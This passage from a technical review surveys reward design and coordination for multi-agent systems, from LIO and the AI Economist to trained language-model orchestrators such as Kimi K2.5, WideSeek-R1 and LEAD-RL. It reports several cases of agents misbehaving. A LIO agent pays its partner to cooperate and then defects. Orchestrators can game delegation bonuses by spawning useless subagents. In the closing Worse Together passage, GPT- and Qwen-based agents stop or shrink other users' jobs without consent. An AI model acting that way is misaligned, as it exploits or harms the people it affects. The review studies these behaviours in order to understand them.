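An agent can also have its own reward function, called an *intrinsic reward*, which it adds to the *extrinsic* reward from the task. In some experiments people write the intrinsic reward, for example as a penalty for earning much more or less than one's teammates. In others it evolves. The outer loop keeps a population of intrinsic rewards, copies the more successful ones with small changes and drops the rest, while the agents learn in the inner loop. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that this evolution is slow, because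 each reward is scored by how agents perform after learning from it.

Their own method, LIO, is faster. Each agent learns an ordinary policy and also an incentive function, a small network that pays other agents for what they do. One round of training works like this:

1. The agents act, and each receives its extrinsic reward plus any payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of both.
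3. The agents act again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to how the others' updates changed its own extrinsic reward, minus a cost for the payments it made.

The last step uses the chain rule. If $\eta_i$ are the weights of agent $i$'s incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ the updated policy of agent $j$, and $J_i$ agent $i$'s extrinsic return, then

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \eta_i} = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \hat\theta_j}.$$

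The first factor measures how a reward from one agent changed what the other learned, and the second measures how that change affected the agent that gave the reward. An outer step therefore requires one policy update instead of a full training run, but the agent giving the reward looks only one update ahead.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO with small networks in a game called Escape Room. An agent that leaves through a door gets 10 points, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. The best total for two agents is therefore 9. With three agents, two must pull the lever, so the best total is 8. LIO came close to both totals over 20 runs, while ordinary learners got negative totals. Agents that could give rewards to others as a normal action succeeded only sometimes, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes and ordinary reinforcement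 learning doesn't credit the giver for that change.

In Cleanup, a harder game, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and only the agent that picks an apple earns a point. With LIO, one agent became the cleaner, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined score approached that of a single controller trained on the joint reward. Agents whose hand-written rewards penalized inequality collected fewer apples and kept competing for them.

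In the outer loop here, each agent adjusts its payments to serve its own extrinsic reward, not the group outcome. In these games that happened to help the group too. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. The pair's total was close to −3, compared with −2 when both agents used LIO. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from exploiting others in this way.

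### A planner that learns to set taxes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) use a separate agent, a planner that sets income tax, to run the outer loop. In their simulated economy, agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. An agent's reward rises with the coins it has and falls with the work it does. A run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. Taxes change what an agent keeps from its work, so the planner in effect adjusts the agents' rewards.

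The planner and the agents learn at the same time. This avoids a full training run for each tax schedule, but it makes both sides chase a moving target. Early on, a planner that is still exploring may set taxes so high that the agents learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the two levels in stages:

- The agents first learned without taxes, while the cost of work rose gradually to its full level.
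- The planner then set nearly random taxes, with a top rate that started at 10% and rose, so that the agents learned to respond to many different schedules.
- Only after that did the planner begin to optimise. The phase with taxes lasted a billion steps.

They compared the result with a formula by the economist Saez, which gives the best tax rates for a simple economy in which everyone makes a single decision. In such an economy, the planner learned practically the same rates as the formula. In the larger simulation it did better, even though Zheng and colleagues had searched for the setting that made the formula perform best:

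| What the planner maximised | Gain over the formula, 4 agents | Gain over the formula, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' utilities, with more weight on the poor | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The gains held up even though high earners learned to avoid tax by bunching their income into certain years. But the gains were smaller with ten agents, and Zheng and colleagues could not explain the tax schedules intuitively. A designer who learns rewards this way may get a better outcome without knowing why the rewards work.

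### Rewards written by language models

A language model can shorten the search by proposing plausible rewards. In Eureka, an early and influential example, GPT-4 took the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, wrote a reward function as a program, and revised it using training statistics. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. These tasks involved little of the credit assignment that makes team rewards difficult to design.

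Researchers first applied the idea to teams by changing the prompt. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for several robots, uses a prompt that includes an example reward function and a reminder that the reward is for a team, not a single agent.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) examines who receives the reward. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs. One has to pass ingredients across, and the other cooks them. A delivery earns 20 points only if the soup contains three onions. The game's built-in extra rewards pay 3 or 5 points for steps such as putting an onion in the pot or picking up a cooked soup, and they go to the chef who takes the step. Agents trained with these extra rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test games, but none earned the 20 points, and most contained a single onion.

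Urgun and Gungor gave GPT-6.1 Sol tools for inspecting the code and past runs, plus a diagnostic program that flagged rewards for worthless soups. The model's first repair penalised those soups, and the agents then delivered nothing. Its second repair also rewarded both agents whenever an onion went into the pot, and the score rose to 110.7. Rewarding the supplier again when a valid soup was ready raised the score to 128.7.

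They then trained new agents on the final rewards and compared them with other designs in two kitchens and a foraging game. Each figure is an average over five training runs:

| Source of the extra rewards | Kitchen with a counter | Kitchen with two work areas | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| People | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model, Eureka's method | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
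| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The language model's reward clearly beat the hand-written one in the second kitchen. In the first, its lead of 21.6 points could be chance because the five runs varied so much, and with twice as much training its lead over Eureka's method shrank to 4.9 points (168.0 against 163.1).

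The hand-written reward in the first column splits the extra points equally between the chefs. When Urgun and Gungor gave the same points for the same steps only to the chef who performed them, the score fell from 65.6 to 0.4, because the supplier had no reason to pass anything across.

GARDEN, Urgun's later system, is designed to avoid searching for a new reward function in every new setting. GPT-6.1 Sol develops one reward program on three scenarios, and Urgun then uses that program unchanged to train new agents on scenarios that weren't used to develop it. In simulated battles, the average win rate on two unseen scenarios was 89.9%, compared with 51.0% for the game's default reward and 79.2% for a method based on Eureka. Nearly all of the gain over the default came from one scenario, a fight of ten units against eleven, where the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%.

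During development, the team won only 22 of 256 battles with one of the model's draft reward functions. The model analyzed the recordings and found that units were missing chances to fire. It removed the penalty each unit received for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. With the next version, the team won 238 battles.

Urgun ran each search only once, so some of GARDEN's lead over the other language-model methods may be luck. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the model, while the others made 18. In all these studies the language model only wrote the reward, and the agents that learned from it were small networks. A search that needs a dozen or more training runs is practical for small networks but would take far more compute for a team of language models.

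### Inferring rewards from what people do or prefer

People can demonstrate the behaviour they want instead of writing a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is best. An algorithm therefore needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. It usually also needs a list of features, such as distance to the goal, so that it only has to find their weights.

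With several agents, the algorithm also needs an assumption about how the demonstrators take one another into account. Suppose a recording shows two hunters who always catch hares worth 3 each. If the algorithm assumes that they work as a perfect team and maximise their total, it must infer that a stag is worth no more than 3 to each of them, and agents trained on that value would have no reason to hunt stags. If it assumes only that each hunter makes the best reply to the other, a stag could be worth 4 or 40, because neither hunter can catch one alone. This second assumption is consistent with the stag hunt but leaves the stag's value unknown.

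People can also compare recordings and say which they prefer. The usual method fits a score $R$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If people prefer run A to run B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, which is useful for tasks no person could perform, such as controlling a hundred robots at once.

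But a comparison of two team runs shows only which team result people prefer. If $R$ is the sum of the two chefs' rewards, people's choices fit an equal split of $R$ just as well as a split that gives all of it to the cook. Urgun and Gungor found that one of those splits can produce a working kitchen and the other almost nothing. The designer can use $R$ as a team reward and accept the noise, or also ask for comparisons between agents. *MARS-RA* (2026) takes the second approach. It ranks the agents' contributions, turns the rankings into scores and adds them as potential-based shaping, so that errors in the rankings cannot change the equilibria.

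### Who writes the outer score?

Each of these methods automates part of the reward and leaves another part to people:

| Method | What training or search determines | What people still write |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The potential, in some versions | The original rewards |
| Reward randomisation | The weight of each rewarded event | The list of events, and the score that picks the winner |
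| Evolved intrinsic rewards | Each agent's extra score for itself | The extrinsic rewards, and the rule for which agents' rewards survive |
| LIO | Payments between agents | Each agent's extrinsic reward, and the limit and cost of payments |
| The AI Economist | Tax rates | The measure of welfare, the agents' own utilities and the tax brackets |
| Urgun and Gungor's method | Extra rewards, and who receives them | The points for a valid soup, the diagnostics and the rule for picking a winner |
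| GARDEN | Extra rewards for a family of scenarios | The task score, the weight of the extra rewards and the rule for picking a winner |
| Demonstrations | The weights of the features | The features, and an assumption about the demonstrators |
| Preferences | A score for each run | The question that judges answer |

The choice of outer score can change which rewards look best, and more training cannot show which score is right. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the Saez formula always beat a version of US federal income tax on the weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the learned taxes also depends on the measure of welfare.

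*The End of Reward Engineering* describes CARD, a system in which the language model that writes the reward also judges whether the resulting behaviour matches the intended objective. This removes the human from each round of the search, but someone still has to tell the model what the objective is. If that description leaves out something people care about, the model may ignore it both when writing the reward and when judging the behaviour.

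Teams of language models face a more ordinary version of the problem because their rewards often combine several scores. These hybrid rewards are the most common type in Zhang's collection, with 15 entries, and Zhang says that how to weight the scores is an open question. People set the weights by hand even for Kimi's orchestrator.

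## How far have training and search got with teams of language models?

Kimi's orchestrator is also the best-known evidence that language models can learn to coordinate. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that decides how many subagents to create and what role and task to give each one. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot says the swarm works "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". This is accurate for the roles and the division of work, but people still designed the tools, the reward and the training tasks.

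### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

The orchestrator can search and browse for itself. It also has a tool that creates a subagent with written instructions and another that gives a subagent a task. Each subagent works alone and returns a single message.

In Moonshot's Kimi, only the orchestrator learns from the team's results. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its development, though Moonshot switched from small ones to larger ones during training. Zhang lists a credit signal for each subagent, which could suggest that the subagents learn too, but Moonshot reports that training leaves out everything they do.

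Moonshot froze the subagents to avoid the credit assignment problem. The orchestrator can then treat their reports like search results, and it no longer has to adapt to teammates that are also learning. But frozen subagents cannot learn to write more useful reports for the orchestrator.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

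The first part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. On its own it can lead to what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself instead of delegating. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide up a task may well do better alone, so training can discourage delegation before the orchestrator gets good at it. The second part, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. But it can increase this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third part, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete.

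Both bonuses fade to zero during training because they would otherwise distort the result. For example, suppose that each bonus can reach 1 and that both weights are 0.2. An orchestrator that works alone and is right 60% of the time averages a reward of 0.60. One that hands out trivial subtasks and gets them all finished might be right only 50% of the time but average 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90. With both weights at zero, the averages are 0.60 and 0.50, so working alone is better. The bonuses keep the orchestrator practising delegation early on, and by the end delegating raises its reward only when it improves the answer. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing the weights and that there is no theory for choosing one.

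### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, using a measure called *critical steps*. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and any subagents it has launched work at the same time, so the stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

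$S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes.

Suppose the orchestrator in the heat-pump example launches its four subagents in one step, they take 12, 9, 15 and 10 steps, and it then writes the answer in one more step. The team has taken 48 steps in total but only 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest job between two subagents that take 8 and 7 steps, the critical steps fall to 14. If it instead adds a subagent that repeats the nine-step job, the count stays at 17. The measure therefore neither rewards nor penalizes duplicated work, although the user would have to pay for the nine extra steps.

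Moonshot also designed the training tasks to encourage delegation. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to use subagents, but a single agent could hardly finish the tasks, such as searching many independent sources, within its step limit.

The table shows Moonshot's reported scores for K2.5 alone and with its swarm. WideSearch tasks require compiling large tables of facts, and the third test is Moonshot's own.

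| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with its swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch three to four and a half times as fast. But much of the gain on BrowseComp comes from having more context to work with. When the single agent could clear its history each time its context filled up, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm's orchestrator was limited to 15 steps on this test, but each subagent could take 100, so the two systems' total steps were not equal. Moonshot does not compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one or with a plan written by an engineer, so the results don't show how much of the system's strong performance comes from learned coordination.

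### Training the whole team on one score

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for a much smaller model. They trained a lead agent and its subagents together, using one set of weights for both roles. The lead agent has only one tool, which launches up to ten subagents at a time. Every agent in a run receives the same training signal, based on how well the final table matches the correct one.

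The model is Qwen3-4B, and the score below is the average item F1 on WideSearch. Item F1 combines the share of the agent's table cells that are correct with the share of all correct cells that the agent found.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

The trained team scored almost as high as DeepSeek-R1 (41.3), a single model about 170 times as large. However, most of the team's advantage over a single agent existed before training, when the human-designed team already scored 11.1 points higher. Training then added 8.8 points to the team and 8.0 to the single agent, so the model may mostly have learned to search better, with or without teammates.

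There is some evidence that the team also learned to coordinate. As Xu and colleagues raised the number of subagents to ten, the untrained team's score began to fall, while the trained team's kept rising. They suggest that the untrained lead agent could not cope with conflicting reports. In another test, replacing the untrained model with the trained one for the lead agent alone raised the score about as much as replacing it for the subagents alone, and replacing it for both worked best.

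The team was allowed far more turns than the single agent it was compared with. The single agent could take 50 turns, while a lead agent with ten turns, ten subagents per turn and 20 turns per subagent could use up to 2,000 subagent turns. The trained team's success rate was also low in absolute terms, with a completely correct table in only 0.4% of attempts.

### Judging each subagent's report

Xu and colleagues chose a shared signal partly because they thought more elaborate credit assignment might invite reward hacking. They acknowledge that it cannot tell a bad plan from a bad search. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, address this with LEAD-RL, which also trains both roles together but judges each subagent's report separately. For each training question:

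1. The team answers the question four times. One model plays every role.
2. A judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the run a reward of 1 or 0. As in GRPO, the team's advantage $A$ compares this reward with those of the other runs.
3. The judge then labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's brief, the report and what the subagent's tools returned. It does not see the team's final answer.
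4. A gate uses the label to decide whether the subagent receives the team's advantage.
5. Training updates the model on what it did in both roles.

A helpful report supplies supported information that advances the search, which may mean ruling out a plausible wrong answer. A harmful one confidently makes a seriously misleading claim. Everything else is neutral, including an unsupported guess that happens to be right. If the judge is less than 80% confident in a helpful or harmful label, the software changes it to neutral. The gate is

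$$g(c,A) = \begin{cases} \max(A,0) & \text{if the report is helpful,} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral,} \\ \min(A,0) & \text{if it is harmful.} \end{cases}$$

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the team had to identify a cricket match from the 1980s using several clues, including a rare kind of dismissal, and then add up its extras (runs not scored off the bat). The main agent picked five candidate matches and gave one to each of five subagents. Four subagents ruled out their matches, the fifth confirmed that its match, between Pakistan and England, was the right one, and the main agent gave the correct answer of 34.

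Suppose a different run fails. One subagent correctly reports the Pakistan–England scorecard, a second finds nothing conclusive, and a third confidently recommends the wrong match. The main agent accepts the third's recommendation and answers 21. If two of the four runs are right and two are wrong, $A$ is −1 for this run.

| Who receives the signal | Shared credit | LEAD-RL's gate |
|---|---|---|
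| Main agent | −1 | −1 |
| Subagent with the correct scorecard (helpful) | −1 | 0 |
| Subagent that found nothing (neutral) | −1 | −1 |
| Subagent that recommended the wrong match (harmful) | −1 | −1 |

With shared credit, training would discourage the useful report as strongly as the misleading one. The gate prevents this, but it doesn't reward the useful report, which would have earned a positive signal only in a successful run. The subagent that honestly reported finding nothing is still penalized, along with the misleading one. LEAD-RL then scales down the subagents' signals so that a run with many subagents doesn't dominate training. Early in training, it multiplies the signals by 0.4 and divides them by the number of subagents with a nonzero signal. There are two here, so each receives −0.2.

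### What LEAD-RL gained

Wu and colleagues compared LEAD-RL with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. All three started from the same model, after supervised fine-tuning on example runs. The results are for BrowseComp. The third column counts steps along the longest branches, much like Moonshot's critical steps.

| Training | Correct answers | Critical-path steps per question | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
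|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then main agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

LEAD-RL answered 2.49 percentage points more questions correctly than joint training with shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5% shorter. But it was less than one point more accurate than the model it started from, and the two other methods made that model less accurate. The gain in efficiency is clearer, with a critical path 39.5% shorter than the starting model's even though the reward does not measure efficiency. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports save the main agent from repeating searches, but they did not test this. The evidence that the reports themselves improved is weaker, because the labels used to measure this came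 from the same kind of judge that guided the training.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training the model, Ling-3-Flash, to imitate example runs. It scored 58.0% as a team before this training and 72.5% after it. Reinforcement learning then added one more point.

Even so, the full training process produced some of the best evidence that language models can learn to delegate. Wu and colleagues tested Ling-3-Flash with and without subagents under the same budget. Before training, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents.

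People designed the system in which the model learned this. They required each brief to contain a limited objective, the relevant evidence and the open questions, and each report to contain findings, citations and remaining doubts. They also added a check on every report before it reaches the main agent and another on the final answer. The model performs both checks, but people decided when they happen and what they cover. People also wrote the judge's rubric, and the judge needs a correct answer to compare reports with. Such an answer is available for cricket trivia but not for a new research question, and if the supposed correct answer is wrong, the judge may mistake an accurate report for a harmful one.

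### Which decisions has training taken over?

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. The three systems use training for different parts of this work.

| Decision | Kimi K2.5 | WideSeek-R1 | LEAD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to create a subagent | Trained, with a temporary bonus | Trained on the final answer, with at most 10 at a time | Trained on the final answer, with at most 16 per run |
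| Whom to delegate to | The orchestrator writes each subagent's role | All subagents are alike | All subagents are alike |
| How to communicate | Designed: a task goes out and one message comes back | Designed in the same way | Designed, with set contents for briefs and reports |
| How to combine results | Trained on the final answer | Trained on the final answer | Trained on the final answer, with a designed check |
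| When to stop | No separate reward; limited critical steps | No separate reward; at most 10 turns | No separate reward; the final check can send work back |

Training and search have changed the communication channel least. In all three systems, subagents report only to the agent that called them, and none can ask a teammate a question. The models learn what to write in their messages, but they write in a language they already knew.

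Zhang found in May 2026 that no method in the survey explicitly trained an agent to decide when to stop, and LEAD-RL doesn't fill that gap. The reward for the final answer discourages LEAD-RL's main agent from stopping too early but not from searching for too long, because extra searches carry no penalty until the budget runs out. This may matter in long training, since the critical path in LEAD-RL's training runs began to grow faster after about 50 updates, without a lasting increase in correct answers.

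Wu and colleagues reward only a correct final answer, which avoids the open question of how to weight several rewards. But they still had to choose how much weight to give the subagents' signals and where to set the judge's confidence threshold.

### The price of practice

Training takes a lot of computation because every attempt is a complete run of the team. Zhang estimates the computation in a run by adding the tokens and tool calls of all the subagents to the orchestrator's own work. Methods like GRPO multiply this total by the number of attempts at each question. Moonshot gives a figure of 4,000 steps per run for the latest swarm in Zhang's survey. At that length, eight attempts at a single training question would take 32,000 steps.

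For each update, LEAD-RL runs the team 128 times, making four attempts at each of 32 questions. Its trained model used about 337,000 tokens per question on BrowseComp. If each training run used a similar number, one update took about 43 million tokens, and the 60 updates that Wu and colleagues recorded took about 2.6 billion.

Xu and colleagues needed around 3,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train their model with 4 billion parameters. Producing the runs took almost 90% of each training step, mainly because the software had to wait for the slowest ones. Training became unstable when subagents could create subagents of their own, so the researchers limited the team to two levels.

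Costs like these make it hard for outside researchers to check whether such training works at the scale of a commercial product. Most of the academic methods in Zhang's survey used runs of 10 to 100 steps. LEAD-RL's critical path of 244 steps is longer but still far short of 4,000. Zhang warns that short runs may make credit assignment look easier than it would be in real use.

### Do trained orchestrators work in other systems?

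An orchestrator that has learned to coordinate in one harness may do less well in another. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators in the same framework, with 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer the problem itself, and the framework hid part of the problem from it. It had to create subagents, choose a model for each from a common pool and combine what they returned.

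| Orchestrator | Average over eight tasks | WideSearch | Finding the cause of a fault | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 35.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, as its training might suggest, but came second to last overall. It did well at finding faults and at the treasure hunt, in which the orchestrator sends out subagents with two different roles to find keys and open chests. It did worse than almost every other orchestrator on WideSearch, where Moonshot reports a score of 79.0 for its swarm. The two scores are not directly comparable, because in SwarmBench the orchestrator had no search tool and its subagents ran on other models. This difference in setup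 probably also explains the poor WideSearch result. That fits Zhang's point that a model trained in one harness behaves differently in another, and it suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to run its own kind of swarm better than teams in general.

Running many subagents at once did not guarantee speed either. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number, because the time saved depends on whether the subtasks are independent and whether one of them holds up the rest. Spending more money helped on mathematics and file downloads but often not on the other tasks.

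Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. The orchestrators got their lowest grades for combining results. That step is also hard to reward separately, because a poor final answer may come from poor reports rather than from poor combining.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, and the best of them would probably score higher. The test still shows that models whose makers have not reported training them for orchestration can outperform one that was trained for it. GPT-5.4 may have had such training, but OpenAI has not said so.

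Orchestrators can also improve without changes to their weights. SwarmExp, a method from Gao and colleagues, summarises past runs as written skills, tricks and descriptions of each subagent model's strengths, then adds them to the orchestrator's prompt. It improved results on several of the tasks. An engineer can read and correct these notes, and may be able to carry them to a new model.

### Searching for a better team

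Another approach searches for a better team design without changing the models. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2024), a language model writes agent designs as programs. The software tests each program on sample problems and archives the results, which the model consults before writing the next program. AFlow (2024) also represents a team's workflow as code, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which earlier workflow to modify next.

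These systems can change which agents take part, what each one does and in what order, but people still supply the sample problems and the scoring method. A search can therefore produce a design that works on the sample problems but fails on others, just as an agent can exploit a flawed reward. In the ADAS experiments, some designs discovered on one set of mathematics problems also beat hand-designed agents on other sets, but such sets have much in common. Moving from mathematics to customer service would be a harder test.

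A search can outscore a hand-designed team without finding better coordination. It might only find that several agents should answer separately and then vote, which also helps a single model, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit showed. Searching is also worthwhile only if the winning design gets enough use, because testing 30 designs on 100 problems takes 3,000 team runs.

Some methods instead learn the team's *topology*, the pattern of who works with whom, and can change it from one problem to the next. Zhang's survey includes several:

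- Puppeteer trains a central orchestrator with the help of a learned critic, and the set of agents can vary during a run.
- Agent Q-Mix adapts QMIX, the method for splitting a team's value among its agents, to learn which agents should be connected.
- MAS-Zero has a language model revise the team's design using its own feedback, without being told the correct answers.

These methods change the part of the protocol that Kimi K2.5, WideSeek-R1 and LEAD-RL leave fixed. It is unclear how much this helps, because each method's gain is measured against a different baseline, and Zhang considers direct comparison impossible.

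### Protocols written by a language model

A language model can also write the messages for agents that are not language models. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for small reinforcement-learning agents, mostly in battles from StarCraft II. Their method, LMAC, works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 reads a description of the task and of what each agent can observe. It then writes a program that turns the agents' observations into messages.
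2. A small network tries to reconstruct the full state of the game from what each agent has seen and received, using 5,000 recorded runs.
3. GPT-4.1 receives a summary of what the agents could not reconstruct and adds to the program.
4. It receives a second summary, of what some agents could reconstruct and others could not, and adds to the program again.
5. The small agents then learn to act with these messages, using QMIX.

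In one battle, a flying scout called an Overseer can see the enemy, and ten ground units have to reach it together. In the first version of the program, the Overseer sent the enemy's position relative to itself, which was not enough for units that didn't know where the Overseer was. The second version added information about the Overseer's position, and the third added a common reference point and labels for teammates. Averaged over four such battles, the win rate was 68.5% with the first version, 77.8% with the second and 82.9% with the third.

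Bae and colleagues also used a version of StarCraft II that changes the units and their starting positions in every game. The table gives the win rates for its three types of army, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| Every agent's observations shared | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Best learned communication | 63.8% | 51.9% | 38.8% |
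| Full state of the game supplied | 64.8% | 56.4% | 40.1% |
| LMAC | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |

LMAC beat every method in which agents learned to communicate. Its lead over agents that could see the full state is within the variation between runs, but even matching them is impressive. Agents that shared all their observations did much worse than agents that sent nothing, probably because they had too much irrelevant input to learn from.

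Part of LMAC's success comes from how its agents process the messages. When Bae and colleagues removed a training term that discourages redundant information, the average win rate in the first set of battles dropped from 82.9% to 66.5%, which is lower than with the first version of the program. But when they put other methods' messages through the same training, the messages written by GPT-4.1 still did better. The comparisons show that a language model can beat trial and error, but none includes a protocol written by an engineer, so they don't show whether it can beat a person.

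LMAC avoids joint exploration because the program fixes what each message contains before the agents start to learn, so only the receivers have to learn how to use the messages. Several other language models wrote programs that worked nearly as well, with average win rates from 79.8% to 81.9%, so the method doesn't depend on one model. Each new task needs its own description and program, although Bae and colleagues report that a finished program can still work after moderate changes to the environment.

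GPT-4.1 improves the program, but people still chose the standard it uses, which is how well every agent can reconstruct the whole state. That standard suits a wide channel but could waste capacity on a narrow one, since Chauhan and Bera showed that the best message contains only what affects the receiver's decision. Bae and colleagues found that LMAC still worked with less communication capacity, but a scout that can send only one bit would need a program written to a different standard.

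## What does human oversight supply, and where does it run out?

People chose the standard that GPT-4.1 used to improve its messages, the points for a valid soup and the bonuses for Kimi's orchestrator. They also do a good deal of work while a team is running and after it has finished. Most of this work makes up for something that training does not yet provide:

| What people do | What it makes up for | Example |
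|---|---|---|
| Write roles and priorities | Individual rewards that lead to a good group result | A manager ranks the repairs that a software release needs |
| Settle conflicts | A shared objective | An owner picks one programming language when three agents each want a different one |
| Read transcripts | Credit assignment | An engineer finds the message that misled the team |
| Check and merge results | A reward that measures the whole objective | A reviewer plays the chess program as well as compiling it |
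| Approve or stop actions | Knowledge of everything an agent might do | A user refuses a command that would delete a database |

Diagnosing failed runs by hand can be slow. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems read complete records of failed runs. They named the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where it began, and kept a label only once all three agreed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an earlier study of the problem, also relied on three experts and several rounds of work. An engineer may need only one such diagnosis to rewrite a rule, as Cemri and colleagues did with ChatDev. Training, however, needs a judgement for every run. LEAD-RL's 60 updates used 7,680 runs, so a language model judged them.

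### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users all need the same limited resource. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In some teams the agents could message one another, and in others, called silent teams, they could not. There were 77 scenarios in four environments:

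- Researchers' agents run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens that is too small for all of them.
- Developers' agents repair faulty code and try to merge it before a software release. They share one or two machines for running tests, too few for every repair.
- Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Each urgent booking displaces a routine patient, whom the agent must then rebook.
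- Personal assistants fill a shared food order or make a group booking. One user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

MAMUBench, the benchmark that Paliskara and colleagues are releasing, consists of all the scenarios except the three software-release ones. The table compares coordinators with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the percentage of urgent cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment.

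| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth environment, teams honoured the special request about half as often as the coordinator. Silent teams rarely honoured it and reached only 7% and 2% of the best result with the token budget. At the clinic, however, silent teams matched or beat the others with four of the five models, probably because all the agents could read shared patient notes.

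Teams failed differently in each environment. In the token-budget environment, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, at the expense of particular users.

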